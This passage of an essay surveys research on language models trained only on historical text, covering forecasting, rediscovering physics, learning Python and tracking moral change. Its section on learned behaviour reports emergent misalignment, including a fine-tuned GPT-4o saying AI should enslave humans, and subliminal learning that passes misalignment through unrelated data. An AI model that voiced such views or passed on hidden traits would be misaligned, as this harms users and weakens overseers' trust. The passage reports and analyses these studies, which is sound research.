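independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand questions about one window are worth about 10, and no number of further questions can raise that above 1/ρ, which is also 10. Four windows would then provide the equivalent of about 40 independent questions.

Comparing two models on the same questions requires less data, because an unexpected war or depression worsens both scores and its effect partly cancels out in the comparison. Researchers may therefore learn that a larger model forecast 1931–1950 better than a smaller one before they can tell how well either forecasts in general. Even a clear win in one period could have a trivial cause. For example, a model that expected disaster everywhere would have done well on 1931–1950 and probably badly on the next twenty years.

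## What have these models shown about invention, new skills and learned behaviour?

Tests of invention avoid one difficulty of testing forecasts, which is that a reasonable forecast can still turn out wrong. A physicist can check a derivation line by line, even if the model reached it by an unusual route.

### General relativity from a 1911 library

The best-known proposal comes from Demis Hassabis, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The theory treats gravity as a curvature of space and time, whereas Newton treated it as a force. Levine and colleagues would like to try the same with ideas from after talkie's cutoff, such as Sikorsky's helicopter patent (1935), Turing's paper on computable numbers (1936) and Carlson's patent on xerography, the process used in photocopiers (1942).

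Much of what Einstein needed for general relativity was in print by 1911. He had published special relativity in 1905 and had argued in 1907 that gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry and calculus of curved spaces. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts.

Most of the physics and mathematics a 1911 model would need was in German, French or Italian. Talkie's corpus is mainly English because its builders are native English speakers and wanted to check the sources closely. A 1911 model built the same way would have to reinvent much that had already been published in other languages. Scanning software can garble even ordinary prose, such as *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, and would probably ruin many of the equations too.

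The researcher would then have to decide what counts as success. A model that compares gravity with acceleration may only be repeating Einstein's argument of 1907. Numerical predictions are harder to fake. In general relativity, the extra turning of a planet's orbit, in radians per revolution, is

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a half the longest diameter of the orbit and e a measure of how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to 43 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Astronomers already had that figure in 1911, however, so a model could adjust a formula until it fitted.

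The bending of starlight by the Sun is a better check. Einstein predicted about 0.83 arcseconds in 1911, general relativity gives about 1.75, and nobody measured the effect until 1919. A model that derived 1.75 could not have copied it from a clean corpus.

In 2026 AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, so nobody needs a model trained on text up to 1911 to find out whether AI can make discoveries. Testing whether such a model can arrive at general relativity could still measure a different ability, because anyone trying to prove a conjecture starts with the exact statement to prove. In 1911 no one had yet stated general relativity, and finding it meant giving up a picture of space that nearly every text in the corpus took for granted.

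The test could also measure how close physicists were to a discovery. A researcher could train models with cutoffs in 1905, 1911 and 1914 and count the hints each one needs to reach general relativity, starting with Mercury's orbit and ending with the suggestion that space is curved. If the 1914 model needed far fewer hints than the 1911 model, the work published between those dates probably brought the discovery much closer.

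Breen doubts that anyone can run the full test but thinks weaker versions are quite feasible, such as questioning a 1911 model closely about the conceptual problems that occupied Einstein. He has found that when he asks talkie about scientific concepts from the 1940s and 1950s, its answers move tentatively towards ideas it lacks the vocabulary to express.

### GPT-1900 and the physics of 1905

Michael Hla, a developer who publishes as mhla, seems to have come closest to running such a test. He trained GPT-1900 further on physics texts, fine-tuned it on conversations and then used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and learns from a score for each one.

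*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes one model trained this way. The model received experimental evidence that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, and had to reason about why that physics failed. The evidence concerned the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal), the radiation of hot bodies, and radioactive decay.

The training method, REINFORCE, is one of the simplest kinds of reinforcement learning. In its usual form, if the model answers a prompt x with y and receives a reward R, training moves the parameters in the direction

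(R − b) ∇ log p(y | x)

Here b is a typical reward, and ∇ log p(y | x) is the direction that makes the answer y more likely. Answers with rewards above b therefore become more likely, and those with rewards below b become less likely.

This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and a later one, v11, did best. The model's documentation omits the scale, the score before reinforcement learning, and who or what judged the answers. A score of 0.58 could therefore mean that the model solved about half the problems or that it wrote vaguely relevant answers to all of them.

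GPT-1900 also had a lot of help, because its prompts included the unexplained results that mattered. Physicists around 1900 had to pick these out from many others. Hla used "no scaffold" in training, which presumably means that the prompts did not lead the model through the reasoning step by step.

The rewards may have hinted at the answer more than the prompts did. Anyone who designs a reward today knows that light comes in quanta. If answers closer to that theory get higher rewards, training will push the model towards it even if the corpus contains no trace of it. A researcher could check this by training a second copy with rewards for a plausible but wrong explanation. If the second copy "discovered" the wrong theory just as readily, the first copy's success would mostly reflect its rewards and show very little about its grasp of physics.

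Hla also published the checkpoint with the highest score. Choosing the best of many checkpoints by their scores on the test itself inflates the result somewhat, because the highest score is partly luck.

Some of the answers may have been in the training text. The model described in *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* is the foundation for the physics versions, and its physics texts run up to 1905. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* reports that the standard base model was trained on some data from after 1900. Planck introduced energy quanta in December 1900 to explain the radiation of hot bodies, and in 1902 Rutherford and Soddy explained radioactivity as one element turning into another. A model trained on texts about both could have recalled the answers to two of the three puzzles.

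To avoid this, Hla trained a separate line of models only on filtered pre-1900 text, with a final stage he calls "discovery" reinforcement learning. A score from those models, with an explanation of how it was judged, would be much better evidence than the 0.58 score.

GPT-1905 is the same size as GPT-1900, but Hla trained it on nearly twice as much text, about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers. It would suit a test on special relativity because Lorentz had published most of the necessary equations by 1904. The model would mainly have to reinterpret them to mean that time itself passes differently for different observers. Hla does not seem to have published physics scores for GPT-1905. A poor score would be hard to interpret, since GPT-1900 does no better than chance on the harder school science questions.

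### Learning Python from a few examples

Levine and colleagues tested whether a model whose corpus ended in 1930 could learn to write Python, a programming language that dates from 1991. Nobody had built a digital computer by 1930. The HumanEval benchmark has 164 problems, each describing a Python function for the model to write.

Levine and colleagues gave HumanEval to date-restricted models of several sizes and to their modern twins. The prompts included randomly chosen Python functions as examples. Each model had 100 tries at each problem, and the researchers counted the problems it solved at least once.

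That is a generous measure. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of at least one success in 100 is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

which is 63% when p is 1%, and still about 10% when p is 0.1%. The measure can therefore detect an ability that is far too unreliable to be useful. That suits an experiment that asks whether the ability exists at all.

The date-restricted models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly and steadily with size. All their correct solutions were one-line programs, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to one of the examples. The comparison would be fairer with a modern twin trained on web pages with the code removed, since neither model would have seen a program before the test.

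The researchers' most interesting example is a cipher that shifts every letter five places along the alphabet. If the letters are numbered from 0 to 25, the cipher replaces the letter x with

y = (x + 5) mod 26

where "mod 26" means starting again at the beginning after the last letter. The letter x itself, number 23, becomes number 2, which is c. To decode, one subtracts instead:

x = (y − 5) mod 26

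The model was given the encoding function and had to write the decoding one. It produced a correct answer by copying the code and changing one plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues write that this "suggests an understanding of inverse functions".

The model may well have applied something it had read to a notation it had never seen, which is what the experiment was designed to detect. Old books explain ciphers and that subtraction undoes addition. The line of code also contains two plus signs, and the model changed the correct one. Changing the other would have broken the program.

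But a model that mostly copies its examples and occasionally makes a mistake could also produce the answer. If it made this particular mistake 1% of the time, it would have a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts. The researchers could distinguish the two explanations by measuring the probability of a minus sign at that point when the prompt asks for a decoder and when it asks for a second encoder. A model that understood the task would favour the minus sign only for the decoder.

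Date-restricted models can contain information from after their cutoff, as talkie's knowledge of the New Deal shows. Levine and colleagues' claim that such models are free of contamination "by construction" is therefore too strong for questions about history. It is much safer for Python, because a modern preface in an old book may well mention Roosevelt but is very unlikely to contain a working program.

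### Does strange behaviour come from the web?

Nearly all modern models have learned from the web, either directly or through text written by other models. Levine and colleagues therefore ask how much of what researchers know about language models is specific to models trained on web text. Two unexpected effects of fine-tuning make good test cases.

Emergent misalignment is a learned behaviour in which training a model to behave badly in one task makes it behave badly in unrelated ones. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks so that it would write programs with security flaws, according to a summary by Nature Asia. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0% for the original model. For example, its response to a request for philosophical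 thoughts was that AI should enslave humans.

The other effect is subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) took a "teacher" model that prefers owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on them. The student came to prefer owls too, although the numbers have nothing to do with owls. Misalignment can spread in the same way.

Researchers reportedly reproduced both effects in talkie in October 2026. Without the study's design and figures, that result is weak evidence. Research on modern models shows that the result, if it holds up, would mean something different for each effect.

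Subliminal learning probably doesn't depend on the web at all. It requires the teacher and the student to have similar base models, and *Subliminal Learning* reports a theoretical result and experiments on small image classifiers which suggest that it is a general property of neural networks. The idea behind the theory fits in a few lines. Suppose both models start from the same parameters, and fine-tuning then moves the teacher's by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how the output responds to each parameter. One small training step towards the teacher's output changes the student's parameters by

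ηJᵀJΔ

where η is the size of the step. Multiplying this by Δ gives η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. So the student moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the input was about.

That argument does not depend on what the models read in pretraining, so finding subliminal learning in talkie would confirm what researchers already had good reason to expect. Failing to find it would be hard to interpret, because in modern models the effect appears or disappears depending on the fine-tuning settings.

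The finding matters when one date-restricted model is used to write training text for another. If both start from the same base model, the first could pass on an unwanted trait through text that no filter would flag. Talkie's conversations with Claude carry less of this risk because the two have different base models, but talkie can still pick up habits that are visible in the text.

Emergent misalignment is more likely to depend on what a model has read. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for its origin in four openly available models. They found patterns of internal activity connected with sarcasm, deception and manipulation, which became stronger when a model trained on misaligned data. When they artificially strengthened single patterns, well-behaved models gave misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They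 could also steer misaligned models almost back to normal.

When researchers searched a million web documents for text related to these patterns, they found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Victorian novels contain such stories too. If talkie shows emergent misalignment, that would mean modern text isn't necessary for it, though stories of this kind might still be necessary.

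Models may also learn bad behaviour from modern stories about wicked machines. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data containing different amounts of text about AI. A keyword filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining data as possible discussion of AI. An early version of the paper's abstract reports that removing most such material made the models significantly less misaligned, and that adding synthetic text about well-behaved AI also helped. According to Aigazine, however, these changes did not prevent emergent misalignment after later fine-tuning.

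A 1930 cutoff removes almost all discussion of AI, apart from a few works such as Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, but it also removes most other text about the modern world. The experiment by Tice and colleagues therefore isolates the effect of text about AI better than Talkie, which can only be used to test whether modern text is needed.

Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the human-written stories did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, whereas synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. Using a modern model to write such pairs for talkie would bring modern text back into its training. The lexical grounding that Luo and colleagues used for TypewriterLM would reduce this problem. The pairs could also cover a subject that a model with a 1930 cutoff can understand, such as quack medicine, instead of computer security.

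The experiment would also need a matching set of good advice. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment in modern models but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. When they trained misaligned models to behave well again, the models seemed to recover quickly, but most of this effect disappeared once they controlled for response length. So talkie's good and bad advice should be equally long.

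Scoring is harder with talkie than with GPT-4o. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, but even before fine-tuning, talkie may say things about empire or women that a modern judge would call harmful. The useful measure is therefore how much more the rate of such answers rises after training on bad advice than after training on good advice. Running the same experiment on the modern twin would show whether training on web text strengthens the effect.

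Model size also matters here. Betley and colleagues found almost no emergent misalignment in GPT-4o-mini and very little in GPT-3.5, both of which are much more capable than talkie. They think the effect depends on a model inferring the bad intent behind its training data, which is fairly advanced. A strong effect in talkie would count against that explanation. If talkie showed no effect, its weakness would be enough to explain the result, and the question about the web would remain open.

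### Nine centuries of moral change

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use historical text in *ProgressGym* to study how moral views have changed. They worry that AI systems trained on today's preferences will reinforce today's moral mistakes, just as a system trained on the preferences of an earlier age might have defended slavery. They want AI systems to learn how moral views have improved in the past so that the systems can help improve them further.

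Qiu and colleagues built 18 models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. The models are not date-restricted, because each started as Meta's Llama 3, which they trained further on text from a single century. They then used modern conversations to teach each model to follow instructions, and had GPT-4 select conversations that belonged to no particular period and expressed no moral preference.

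To compare the models' values, the researchers used 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas, principles and worldviews. They turned each model's answers into 19 numbers, such as how far it conforms to "do not deceive" or how much weight it gives to authority. They then set three challenges for methods of training an AI system:

- In PG-Follow, the system has to keep its values close to those of each century as it arrives.
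- In PG-Predict, it has to anticipate the values of later centuries.
- In PG-Coevolve, the century models also learn from the AI system's output, so a bad system can hold back moral change.

The score for PG-Predict is

Σₙ Σₘ max₍ₖ≥ₘ₎ sim(sₖ, aₙ)

where aₙ stands for the AI system's values at step n, sₖ for the values of century k, and sim for how similar they are. For each starting century m, the system gets credit for its closest match among that century and all later ones. A system whose values are closest to the twenty-first century's gets that match counted for every starting century, while one closest to the thirteenth century's gets its best match counted only once. The formula thus treats later values as better by definition, which is a large assumption to build into a study of moral progress.

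Starting from Llama 3 makes this worse. The whole historical collection contains about 39 billion characters, or very roughly 10 billion tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. A "sixteenth-century" model was therefore trained on far more text about the abolition of slavery than about anything in its own century, and its answers may reflect modern values. If the AI system in PG-Predict also starts from a modern model, it could do well simply because it retains modern knowledge.

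The models are still useful for comparing training methods. PG-Follow needs a target that changes over time, and it matters less whether those changes exactly match the changes in English opinion. But the models aren't reliable evidence of what people believed in 1550, or of how moral change works. Chronologic supports this caution, because it found that further training on old text changed a modern model's style much more than its knowledge.

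The sources also change from century to century. About 69% of the text comes from a collection of American-style legal documents that begins in 1710, judging by the document counts and average lengths that Qiu and colleagues give. Before 1473, all of it comes from Project Gutenberg, whose books are about 90% English, so some of the medieval texts are probably later translations. The researchers found that religion became more prominent in the texts of the sixteenth century and much less so after the seventeenth, and they connect this with the Reformation and the Enlightenment. Some of the decline may come from the change in sources, because court records discuss religion less than the printed books of the sixteenth century do.

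Date-restricted models could fix part of this problem. Models trained on the same mix of genres, with cutoffs in, say, 1800, 1850 and 1900, could not draw on moral views from after their cutoffs. There is far too little text to do the same for the thirteenth century.

### Texts and the people who wrote them

Qiu and colleagues call their models proxies for the humans of each century. Michael Varnum and co-authors similarly hope that historical models can reflect the "collective mentality" of the people who wrote the texts. Underwood and colleagues, like Poibeau, doubt that a model of texts is a model of minds. They add that compressing many documents into one model may flatten the differences between their authors, making it hard for the model to produce text from any particular point of view.

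Talkie provides some evidence for both worries. Breen asked 70 separate runs of the model for its profession, age and home. The personas it gave were overwhelmingly male, with professions such as physician, journalist and compositor, and a surprising number were Londoners. This roughly matches the kinds of people who got into print.

The builders' choices also affect how a model talks. Breen thinks that talkie's base model contains a good deal of knowledge about the 1920s, but that its conversational version sounds late Victorian because it was trained to converse using works such as *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette* (1859). He suggests that training the same base model on Old Bailey trials instead would give it a different voice and different assumptions. Hla removed strong opinions and political positions from the conversations used to prepare GPT-1900 for physics. If a historian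 found that model mild-mannered, this would be a result of the filtering and not evidence about the 1890s.

Breen also warns against asking a model to describe Abraham Lincoln's depression or his private reasoning about emancipation. A date-restricted model would sound more like Lincoln's contemporaries than a modern one does, but it has no access to what he left unwritten, so the result would be historical fiction. Breen would ask about a writer's "mental furniture" instead. A model trained on the works of the seventeenth-century scholar Athanasius Kircher could show which authorities he tended to cite on volcanoes or magnetism, and which claims he made confidently that no modern scholar would make.

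This objection has little force against the tests of invention, coding and fine-tuning. In those tests the researcher is studying the model itself, so it doesn't matter whether talkie's decoding function resembles anything a person of 1930 would have thought of. The objection applies fully to experiments that use models in place of people.

Breen proposes simulating a thousand ordinary French people of the late eighteenth century, based on legal, financial and personal records, and having them debate whether to overthrow the monarchy. He accepts that the outcome would not reveal what really happened in 1789. Researchers could still check part of the simulation. In the spring of 1789, communities all over France wrote lists of grievances for the king, and thousands of these lists survive. If researchers kept them out of the training text, they could compare the simulated villagers' complaints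 with the real ones.
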